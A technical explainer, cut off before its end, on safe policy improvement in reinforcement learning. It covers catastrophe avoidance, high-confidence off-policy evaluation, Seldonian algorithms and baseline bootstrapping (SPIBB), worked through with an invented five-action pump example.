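# Safe policy improvement from baseline policies and demonstrations without experiencing catastrophes

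## The problem of improving a policy when some mistakes cannot be tried

Safe policy improvement is the problem of improving a decision rule that already works acceptably, without causing serious harm in the process. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The usual method is trial and error, in which the program tries actions, observes the rewards that follow and comes to favour the actions that earned more. This is harmless in a board game, but in a hospital ward or a chemical plant, one wrong action may do damage that no later good performance repairs. Such damage is called a catastrophe, even when it is not a large disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) applies the word to any irreparable harm, including serious medical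 errors and the crash of a robotic vehicle.

Where some mistakes cannot be tried, an operator or an older controller usually already makes the decisions tolerably well and leaves records. A learner can start from that policy and those records, or from demonstrations by a human expert, and depart from them only where there is evidence that the change is sound. How much the learner can improve depends on what the records contain.

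### States, actions and logged data

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a state s (such as a gauge reading or a patient's condition) and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s.

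The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy, V(π), is its expected return, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory for tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the sharpest guarantees exist.

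Logged data record the state, the action, what followed, and usually the reward at each past step. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the data. The baseline policy, π_b, is the one a method is meant to improve, and it is often the same as the behaviour policy. Offline reinforcement learning means learning from logged data with no new interaction. N(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in the log in state s.

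The support of the behaviour policy is the set of states and actions that it reaches with positive probability. The log is only a sample of the policy's decisions, so it may not cover the whole support. For example, an action that the policy takes on average once in 10,000 decisions is in the support, but has about a 90% chance of being absent from a log of 1,000 decisions.

### Why a penalty comes too late

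A large negative reward can teach a learner to avoid catastrophes, but the learner finds out about the penalty by receiving it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that without prior knowledge, a model-free learner (one that builds no model of its surroundings) avoids a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one.

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents on three Atari games in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as letting the paddle in Pong drift near the bottom of the screen. One agent was penalized for each catastrophe but never blocked from causing more. It caused far fewer than an agent with no oversight, which caused more than ten thousand in each game, but its rate did not appear to be falling towards zero in any of the three. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could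 earn in an episode, so it should have stopped after a few catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues traced the failure in Pong to forgetting. As the network learned other things, it forgot to avoid the catastrophic area, and the agent had to enter it again to relearn this.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) had already reported the same pattern in deep Q-networks, an early kind of neural-network learner, on toy problems. Adding a second network that predicts danger and does not forget worked on those problems. The repeated catastrophes are therefore an engineering fault that can probably be fixed. Better memory cannot prevent the first catastrophe, though, because the learner has no earlier one to remember. Training in a simulator lets the first catastrophe happen harmlessly, but only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the dangerous situations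 accurately.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a minimal example of the difficulty, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever, and the other leads to low reward forever.

Swapping the labels on the two actions changes nothing the learner has observed, so its behaviour must stay the same. If it picks the left action with probability p, it lands in Hell with probability 1 − p in one of the two worlds and p in the other, and one of those probabilities is at least a half. No algorithm can do better, because the observations are the same in both worlds.

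The danger of exploration extends beyond small examples, even to learners that explore patiently. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents whose performance is certain to approach the best attainable in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep testing everything, infinitely often, because some rare opportunity might always remain undiscovered. The paper proves that if the true environment does not offer near-perfect rewards forever, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or pass permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

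Such an agent still counts as optimal because the definition compares it with the best policy from its current state, and in a state it cannot recover from, every policy does equally badly. The theorem gives no timescale, and no practical system aims at optimality in every computable environment, so the result is better read as a reason for caution about that goal than as a prediction about real systems. But it does show that thorough exploration will not eventually solve the problem.

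Plaut and colleagues group the possible solutions by their assumptions. The first assumes that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone resets the learner after each episode. The second supplies prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe. The third provides a mentor, a person or trusted policy that the learner may ask for help. Assuming recoverability rules out catastrophes by definition, so the remaining options are prior knowledge and help from a mentor.

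### A pump with five actions

An invented example shows the uses and limits of a log as prior knowledge. A controller manages the pressure in a pipe. There is one state, "pressure high", and each decision immediately earns a payoff between 0 and 1, so discounting does not matter. The baseline policy has made 1,000 decisions.

| Action | Times in the log | Observed mean payoff | True mean payoff |
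|---|---|---|---|
| Vent a little | 700 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vent a lot | 290 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bypass | 10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Close slowly | 0 | none | 0.95 |
| Close fast | 0 | none | bursts the pipe |

The learner sees everything except the last column. The baseline's value is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.29 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.45, or about 0.53.

The simplest way to try to improve on the baseline policy is to pick the action with the best observed mean. This rule picks bypass, whose ten uses happened to go well, and lowers the value to 0.45. If each payoff is either 0 or 1, an action with a true mean of 0.45 succeeds eight or more times in ten about 3 percent of the time. But seven successes would have been enough to beat venting a lot, and such an action succeeds seven or more times about 10 percent of the time. In a plant with a hundred such states, the rule would choose bypass in roughly ten of them.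 Taking a maximum over noisy averages favours the actions whose averages are too high, and those are mostly the ones with few observations.

A longer log does not always help. Chen and colleagues give a case with two actions, one with mean reward 1 and one with mean reward 0, where the log contains the bad action exactly once. Half the time, the good action's average is slightly below 1. At least 15 percent of the time, the single observation of the bad action is above 1. These events are independent, so the rule picks the bad action at least 7.5 percent of the time, however long the log is. The remedy in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) is to subtract from each average a penalty that shrinks as the number of observations grows. This is called pessimism, because uncertain actions get low estimates. If the penalty on ten observations is large enough,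 the learner rejects bypass and chooses venting a lot, for a value of 0.60.

The two closing actions remain. If their true outcomes were swapped, so that closing slowly burst the pipe and closing fast earned 0.95, the 1,000 records would be the same. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, except that the learner can avoid both actions and keep venting. Methods built on logs do this. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) notes that an action with no data in some state is disabled there in the learner's estimated model. The pipe never bursts, but the learner never earns 0.95 either. It misses a gain of 0.35, five times the 0.07 it gained by switching to venting a lot.

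Avoiding actions that are missing from the data protects the learner, but it also limits what the learner can achieve. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) gives an extreme example in which the only action without observations has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. A pessimistic learner never selects that action, so it misses the full reward in every round. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats exploration as outside the scope of an offline method and accepts that finding a high-reward region may be impossible if the data doesn't cover it.

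The more reliably a baseline policy avoids catastrophes, the fewer examples of them its log contains. A thousand records from a pump that never burst contain no information about what makes a pump burst, and a million more from the same baseline wouldn't either. That knowledge has to come from somewhere else, such as an engineer who knows the valves.

### Three meanings of "safe"

In much of this literature "safe" refers to average return. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) calls a policy safe if it is guaranteed to perform better than the baseline. The usual statement is a little weaker, and has two adjustable numbers:

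Pr( V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The tolerance ζ is the loss we are prepared to accept, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For the pump, ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 would mean that the new policy is worth at least 0.51, except in the 5 percent of logs for which the guarantee fails. The probability concerns the log and the procedure, since the policy itself is either good enough or not. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes calling a policy safe in this sense as stating a belief about it given the data.

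"Safe" can also mean that the probability of catastrophe is no higher than before, or stays below a fixed limit. A guarantee about average return does not ensure either. Suppose that venting a lot wears out a seal, and that the seal fails catastrophically once in 5,000 uses. The 290 recorded uses would most likely show no failure. A learner that now vents a lot on every decision raises the average payoff from 0.53 to about 0.60, but also raises the rate of catastrophe from about one in 17,000 decisions to one in 5,000. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) criticize methods for this reason when they call a performance guarantee against a baseline "safety". Their method bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state, but somebody must first list the unsafe states and specify which transitions are possible.

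Many researchers measure expected cost instead of the probability of catastrophe. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) approves a new policy for release when, with high confidence, its expected cumulative cost is below a threshold. Expected cost is an average, so many minor accidents can count as much as one severe accident. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which leaves the world worse than if nobody had deployed the robot but is hardly a catastrophe. They measure the degree of catastrophe by how far value falls below what it would have been with no agent in the world, rather than below the value of a baseline policy.

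The strictest meaning of safety is that no catastrophe happens during learning. Saunders and colleagues use this meaning, which is easy to overlook because a policy can avoid catastrophes after training even if it caused many while learning. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, call a policy safe if its average cost stays under a limit after 500 million training steps. They must report violations during training separately because this definition doesn't cover them.

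The total risk across all steps matters here. If a learner's chance of catastrophe at step t is 1/t, starting from the second step, its average risk per step approaches zero, which usually counts as success in learning theory. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe for T steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … = 1/T, so after a thousand steps it has almost certainly caused one. Plaut and colleagues (2024) therefore require the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero.

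An offline method trivially meets the strict standard while it learns, because it only reads a log. The danger begins when someone deploys the new policy.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what someone has to supply before they can start, and this often settles which of them is available at all.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Testing a new policy on old records | Logs with rewards, and the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each logged action |
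| Keeping the baseline where data are scarce | Logs with rewards, and a baseline whose action probabilities the learner can look up or estimate |
| Conservative offline reinforcement learning | Logs with rewards |
| Imitation | Demonstrations, usually without rewards |
| Asking for help | A mentor who answers while the learner runs |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | The trusted policy's probabilities, and a reward to improve |
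| Repeated small steps | A safe starting policy, and permission to run each new policy and collect data |

Some of these requirements can be relaxed. If nobody can query the old controller, the learner can estimate its action probabilities from the log, as *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) does. Learning is also sometimes possible without rewards. In Plaut and colleagues' work, the learner never observes payoffs, because each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and in practice one can see only whether a catastrophe happened.

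Safe policy improvement cannot do without a trustworthy starting point. A method that falls back on the baseline where data are scarce repeats whatever the baseline does there, and Galesloot and colleagues call the safety of that fallback a critical assumption. Demonstrations carry a similar but less direct risk, because the policy learned from them is only a copy of the human's behaviour. Saunders and colleagues warn that any difference between the human and the copy can produce an unsafe action, and that later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour into a policy that began without it.

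## Testing a new policy on old records before it runs

Before deploying a new policy, an operator can use off-policy evaluation to estimate its value from records that another policy produced. High-confidence off-policy evaluation adds a lower bound that the true value exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. If that bound is above the baseline's value, the operator has statistical grounds for switching to the new policy.

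### Reweighting the log

The log shows what happened under the wrong policy. Importance sampling corrects for this by counting a recorded run more heavily if the new policy would have been likelier to produce it, and less heavily otherwise. For a run τ with states s₁ … s_T and actions a₁ … a_T, the weight is

w(τ) = π(a₁ | s₁)/π_b(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T)/π_b(a_T | s_T)

The estimate of V(π) is the average of w(τ)R(τ) over the logged runs, where R(τ) is the return of run τ. The state transition probabilities cancel in w(τ) because the plant responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it, so the estimate doesn't require a model of the plant.

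The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over possible logs. If the baseline produces run τ with probability P_b(τ) and the new policy with probability P(τ), then w(τ) = P(τ)/P_b(τ), and the expected weighted return is

Σ P_b(τ) × [P(τ)/P_b(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) = V(π)

In the pump example, suppose a candidate policy vents a lot 99 percent of the time and vents a little otherwise. Each recorded "vent a lot" gets the weight 0.99/0.29 = 3.41, each "vent a little" gets 0.01/0.70 = 0.014, and each "bypass" gets 0. The weighted average over the 1,000 records is 0.60, which is the candidate's true value.

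### From an estimate to a lower bound

An average over a finite log can be too high by luck. Concentration inequalities bound how far an average is likely to differ from the true value, but the common ones depend on the largest value that could occur, which is enormous for weighted returns. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, give an example from a simplified version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over 100,000 runs of up to 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, while the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

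Their remedy is to cap each weighted return at a threshold c. They first rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Capping can then only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. Writing Y for the capped returns, with mean Ȳ and sample variance s² over n runs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

V(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

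A high cap inflates the last term, and a low cap throws away real return. Thomas and colleagues choose c on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. On the Mountain Car runs, the 95% lower bounds came out as follows:

| Inequality | What it depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value and sample variance | −129,703 |
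| Anderson | Largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Capped | Threshold c and sample variance | 0.154 |

No return can be below 0, so the two negative bounds are uninformative. Even the capped bound needs a lot of data when rewards are rare. In a simulation of online advertising, fitted to data from a large company's website, the new policy raised the expected clicks per run from 0.0765 to 0.086. It took 2 million runs to show with 95% confidence that this was an improvement. The website could collect that many because it had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but a hospital ward has too few patients to do the same.

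### High confidence policy improvement

A lower bound can judge a policy, but someone still has to find a policy worth judging. Searching and testing on the same records is dangerous, because two tests that each err 5 percent of the time can together err up to 10 percent of the time, and a search may try thousands of policies. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore allow only one test:

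1. Split the log, with a fifth of the runs for searching and the rest for testing.
2. Search the smaller part for a single candidate. Among policies predicted to pass the coming test, take the one with the best predicted return. If there are none, take the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound on the larger part.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required performance. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

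In the pump example, 800 records remain for the test. Suppose that payoffs are 0 or 1, that the test records match the true averages, and that the cap is 3.41, which is high enough to leave every value unchanged. The estimate is 0.60. Subtracting 0.12 for the variance term and 0.04 for the cap term leaves a lower bound of 0.44. This is below the baseline's value of 0.53, so the procedure finds no solution, even though the candidate is better. The candidate would need about 3,300 test records to pass.

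Thomas and colleagues also tried two bounds that are usually tighter but hold only approximately. One is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution. The other is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the log many times. They call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe" because their assumptions are reasonable but false. The t-test gives the pump candidate a bound of 0.52, which is still below the required 0.53 but passes if the operator tolerates a loss of 0.02.

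In the experiments, δ was 0.05 and the required performance was an estimate of the starting policy's performance. On Mountain Car, no change ever passed the test under the exact bound with 50 runs, but improvements did with 900. With 5,000 runs, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. With few runs, the search tended to overfit, choosing candidates that looked excellent on the search data but then failed the test. Restricting the search to mixtures of the starting policy and a new one reduced the number of runs needed from 900 to 400.

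Daedalus, an iterative version of the method, collects new runs with the best policy approved so far and then searches again. With the bootstrap, it found improvements after as few as 50 runs. It approved a bad policy less than 0.6 percent of the time on Mountain Car, well under the permitted 5 percent, and never in a small gridworld or a marketing task. The marketing result averages only ten trials, so the lack of errors there is weak evidence.

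Daedalus's guarantee holds for each round separately. The paper stated that the chance of at least one bad approval over k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything, so an operator who plans that many rounds needs a much smaller δ from the start. The version used in the experiments also reused old test data in later rounds, so its guarantee no longer strictly holds after the first policy change. All of these guarantees assume that the plant keeps behaving as it did when the log was made.

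### Letting the user define the harm

The tests above protect average return. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to harms that the user defines. They call such algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour g, which is positive when a solution is unacceptable, and the algorithm a must satisfy

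Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where a(D) is the solution it returns from data D. In the reinforcement learning version, the user only has to recognize harm in a recorded run, for instance by scoring the run −1 if harm occurred and 0 if not. The constraint is then that harm must not become more frequent than under the baseline.

The main test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. A formula with two adjustable settings determined the patient's insulin dose before each meal, and too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. Each day in the log used settings drawn at random from a physician's range, and the learner could switch to any of 27 narrower ranges.

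An ordinary algorithm often chose a range that made low blood sugar worse, even though its reward already penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm was allowed to do this 5 percent of the time but never did in 200 trials. It sometimes found a change after one month of data, and always did after about 180 days. Its caution caused little delay here, because it began to return changes frequently after about 75 days of data, which is about what the ordinary algorithm needed to become safe 95 percent of the time.

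The algorithm protected only against the harm it was told to limit, and time spent with high blood sugar went up. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, each of the 27 ranges either broke the constraint or lowered the return, and the algorithm correctly found no solution on every trial. The guarantee was also approximate because it relied on the t-test. If a harm is too rare to appear in the log, the test's data for that harm are all zeros, and a dangerous candidate policy can pass.

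### Why long runs defeat the weights

Suppose ten pump decisions form a single run, because each venting affects the pressure at the next decision. A run in which the baseline vented a lot all ten times gets a weight of 3.41 to the tenth power, or about 215,000. The baseline produces such a run about once in 238,000 attempts, while the candidate produces one 90 percent of the time.

A log of 1,000 decisions holds 100 runs of ten decisions each. In nearly nine out of ten such logs, every run has a weight below 0.02, so the estimate of the candidate's value is close to zero. The estimate is still unbiased, because very rare logs give huge overestimates that balance the many near zero. The weights should average 1, but measuring that average with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 19 million runs.

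The capped bound is safe here because it rejects the candidate, but it is also less likely to ever approve a good policy. Smaller changes help when there are few decisions. Raising the probability of "vent a lot" from 0.29 to only 0.35 gives a largest weight of 6.6 over ten decisions, but about 150 million over a hundred.

The insulin experiment avoided multiplying ratios because it drew the controller's settings once a day, so each day had a single density ratio however many doses it contained. This works only if the controller that produced the records randomizes its settings for each run, which an existing controller may not do.

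### Ways to reduce the variance

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, let a model do most of the work and use the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate is

V̂(s) + ρ(r − R̂(s, a))

Here R̂ is the reward the model predicts for the logged action, V̂ is the value it predicts for the new policy, and ρ is the density ratio. Errors in the model do not bias the estimate if the model was fitted on separate data, and accurate predictions reduce the variance. For one pump decision, a model that predicted the true mean rewards would cut the variance from 1.67 to 0.81. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the rewards.

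Jiang and Li prove that, without assumptions about how histories relate to each other, no unbiased estimator can remove the variance due to random transitions. The squared product of the density ratios still multiplies this variance, so it matters over long runs. On Mountain Car, their estimator nevertheless led to much better policies than plain importance sampling, mainly because it could approve candidates further from the baseline. When they deliberately supplied bad candidates, their estimator was about as safe as importance sampling, given 5,000 runs. Both methods used approximate confidence limits because exact ones are usually too pessimistic in practice.

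Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, go further and drop the importance weights. Their method fits a model of the environment to the log and simulates the new policy in it. It repeats this on 2,000 resampled logs and takes a low percentile of the results as its lower bound. On Mountain Car, it needed far less data than importance sampling. On a second task, steering around cliffs, it did well with a suitable model. With a model that could not represent the true dynamics, the bound converged to a wrong value that more data would not correct. The bound happened to be too low, but if it had been too high, bad policies would have been approved. Hanna and colleagues still recommend exact importance-sampling bounds where safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data.

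Another approach replaces the long product with a single ratio of how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action. For the pump, this ratio is 3.41 at any horizon. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is one example of this approach. In larger problems the ratio is unknown, and estimating it introduces further errors.

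Recent work has also tightened the bounds, mostly for one-step decisions. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) builds a lower bound from a betting argument, which rules out a possible mean if betting against it would have made a large profit on the data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), replacing the hard cap with logarithmic smoothing gives bounds that hold for selecting a policy as well as evaluating one. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes that two-sided bounds lose precision by treating both tails alike, because weighted returns have a much longer upper tail. Such bounds could help the pump candidate pass on fewer than 3,300 records, but its log would still lack the ten-step runs.

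### What the log must contain

Calculating the weights requires the baseline's action probabilities. A computer controller can store them, but a doctor cannot say how likely she was to choose another drug. The tester can estimate the probabilities from the log, but the exact guarantee above assumes they are known. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) studies this use of estimated probabilities. The baseline must also vary its actions. If it always does the same thing in a given state, its log contains no evidence about any alternative there.

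The records need to cover only what the tested policy does, which is why *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls evaluation strictly easier than finding the best policy. Actions that the old policy never takes still cannot be scored. For example, a candidate might vent a lot half the time and close the valve fast the other half. The records contain no fast closings, so that half adds nothing to the estimate, which comes to 0.30. Thomas and colleagues prove that such estimates are too low on average, which keeps the lower bound valid.

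Weighted importance sampling, a popular variant, lacks this protection. It reduces the variance by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, but it would give the same candidate a value of 0.60, which leaves out the half that bursts the pipe.

The protection also requires that 0 be the worst possible return. If a burst pipe counts as −1,000, the tester must rescale all returns so that −1,000 becomes 0, which leaves ordinary payoffs close together near 1. With the rescaled returns, the tester can use the 800 test records to certify only that the original candidate, which never touches the closing actions, is worth more than about −185 in the original units.

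Finally, the test passes or fails a policy as a whole, so one badly supported change can make a candidate fail even if its other changes are all sound. Baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) instead decides separately for each state and action whether the logged data justify leaving the baseline.

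## Keeping the baseline policy where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposed SPIBB, a method that departs from the baseline only for actions that the log records often enough. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the statistical bootstrap. SPIBB produces a new policy directly from the log, without a separate test that the policy must pass.

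### The algorithm

SPIBB needs the log, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold N∧. It works as follows:

1. Count N(s, a) for every state and action.
2. Estimate a model of the environment. The estimated probability of moving to s′ is the fraction of those N(s, a) occasions on which s′ came next, and the estimated reward is the average recorded reward.
3. Mark every state and action with N(s, a) < N∧ as uncertain.
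4. Starting from the baseline, compute Q(s, a) for the current policy in the estimated model.
5. Build a new policy. In each state, every uncertain action keeps exactly the probability that the baseline gives it. All the remaining probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest Q.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Without the restriction in step 5, the procedure would be policy iteration, a standard way to solve a known Markov decision process. The restriction adds almost no computing time. Laroche and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the policy with the highest value in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline on uncertain actions.

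In the pump example with N∧ = 50, venting a little (700 uses) and venting a lot (290 uses) are well observed, while bypass (10 uses) and the two closing actions (no uses) are uncertain. Bypass therefore keeps its 1 percent probability, the closing actions stay at zero, and the remaining 99 percent goes to venting a lot. The new value is 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.45, or about 0.60, up from 0.53. The lucky average of 0.80 for bypass does not raise its probability, because an uncertain action cannot gain any.

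Any threshold from 11 to 290 gives the same result. At 10 or below, SPIBB treats bypass as well observed and assigns it all the probability, which lowers the value to 0.45. Above 290, SPIBB treats venting a lot as uncertain too and returns the baseline unchanged.

The probability of the closing actions stays at zero for any threshold of at least 1. This protection against a burst pipe depends only on the baseline never closing the valve fast, not on statistics.

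### The guarantee

Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, V_max the largest possible size of a return, and V̂ a policy's value in the estimated model. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy π is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − ( V̂(π) − V̂(π_b) )

The first part of ζ allows for errors in the estimated model and shrinks as the threshold rises. The second is the improvement that the model predicts. If the predicted improvement is larger, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

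The proof starts from a concentration inequality. With probability 1 − δ, the estimated next-state probabilities of every well-observed action are within a total distance ε of the true ones, where ε is the square root in the formula. The logarithm contains |S||A| because the bound must hold for every state and action, and 2^|S| because it must hold for every possible set of next states.

The estimates for uncertain actions may be badly wrong, so the proof does not use them individually. Every policy available to SPIBB gives uncertain actions the same probabilities as the baseline does. The proof can therefore group each well-observed action with the copied baseline actions that follow it, up to the next free choice, and treat the sequence as one long action. Because the baseline produced the log, the log contains representative samples of the outcomes of these long actions.

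An error of ε in each long action changes a policy's value by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). The model's value estimates may be too high for the new policy and too low for the baseline, each by up to this amount, and the two errors add up to give the factor of 4.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is a rough planning horizon, equal to 20 steps at γ = 0.95. For a fixed V_max, the first part of ζ grows only in proportion to this horizon, which gives SPIBB a large advantage over importance sampling on long tasks. However, SPIBB's theorem covers only tasks with finitely many states.

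For the pump, with N∧ = 50 and δ = 0.05, the first part of ζ is 1.96 and the predicted improvement is 0.07, so the new policy is guaranteed to be at most 1.89 worse than the baseline. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this guarantees nothing, even though the new policy is in fact better. Lowering ζ to 0.02 would require a threshold N∧ of about 24,000.

### A looser variant

SPIBB keeps an uncertain action's probability even when the action looks bad. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant in which uncertain actions may lose probability but never gain it. They illustrate the difference with one state and four actions:

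| Estimated Q | Baseline probability | Well observed? | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The looser variant has no safety theorem. Once the new policy departs from the baseline on uncertain actions, the log no longer contains samples of the multi-step actions used in the proof. In practice, a rarely used action may still be important, such as opening an emergency valve, and a few unlucky records would be enough to remove it from the new policy.

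In most of the experiments, however, the looser variant was both safer and better than SPIBB. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which tends to choose better-than-average actions. The actions it seldom takes are usually poor, so dropping them helps. When they generated the log with a random policy instead, SPIBB did slightly better than the looser variant.

### Gridworlds and random tasks

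The first test was a 5 × 5 grid. The learner starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the opposite corner. Each move has a 75 percent chance of going in the intended direction, a 5 percent chance of going in the opposite direction, and a 10 percent chance of going to each side. With γ = 0.95, the baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best policy had a value of 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs at each size, with sizes ranging from 10 to 10,000 runs per log. They trained a policy on each log with each method and computed the policy's true value. They measured safety by the average value over the worst 1 percent of logs.

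A learner that simply optimized the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but it sometimes did worse with a larger log. Its worst 1 percent of policies were very bad, at times even with very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log could still contain only one or two examples of them, which misled the learner as the bypass records did. In their worst 1 percent of policies, SPIBB and its looser variant did at least as well as the baseline, except that SPIBB fell slightly below it with low thresholds and logs of only 10 runs. With N∧ = 20, both still came close to the best policy on large logs.

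The competing methods were harder to use. High confidence policy improvement, the test-based method of Thomas and colleagues, was nearly safe but performed well below the best policy, even though Laroche and colleagues had lowered its confidence level to 10 percent to get a reasonable compromise. A robust method, which optimizes against the worst plausible model, produced policies that stayed in the well-recorded middle of the grid and did not head for the goal. A method that subtracts a penalty from poorly recorded rewards matched the looser variant's average at a penalty setting of 0.003, but at 0.004 its policies avoided the goal, and at 0.002 they were about as unreliable as the unrestricted learner's.

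Laroche and colleagues then generated random tasks and gave each one baselines of different quality. When the baseline was barely better than random choice, the unrestricted learner performed better than SPIBB on small logs and was also safer, because almost any change was an improvement. Only SPIBB and its looser variant were safe in the worst 1 percent of runs when the baseline was nearly optimal. A baseline that already avoids catastrophes in a plant or hospital is more likely to resemble these nearly optimal baselines.

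### Counting in a continuous world

A helicopter never returns to exactly the same position and velocity, so every count would be 0 or 1. Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with pseudo-counts. Each recorded use of the same action adds a number between 0 and 1, depending on how close the recorded state is to the current one. They then trained a deep Q-network to predict the following target for each recorded step:

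r + γ [ Σ π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + p × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over the uncertain actions in the next state s′, and the maximum is over the well-observed ones. The baseline gives the well-observed actions a total probability of p. The network thus learns the value of following the baseline on uncertain actions and choosing freely among the rest.

In the test, a simulated helicopter had to land near a target in noisy conditions, for a reward between −1 and 10. An ordinary deep Q-network trained on logs of 10,000 steps averaged about −0.5, below the baseline, and its worst 10 percent of runs averaged the lowest possible score. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average for thresholds of 1 or more, and in its worst 10 percent of runs for thresholds of 8 or more.

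No theorem covers this version, and it depends on a sensible measure of similarity, which is easy to find for positions and velocities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* notes that pseudo-counts designed to encourage exploration were not reliable enough for this purpose. A cautious learner needs to recognize every unfamiliar state, while missing one does little harm to a learner that is exploring.

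### Eight million observations, or twenty

Laroche and colleagues also give the count at which a learner could optimize the whole estimated model without ever falling back on the baseline:

N∧ = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)

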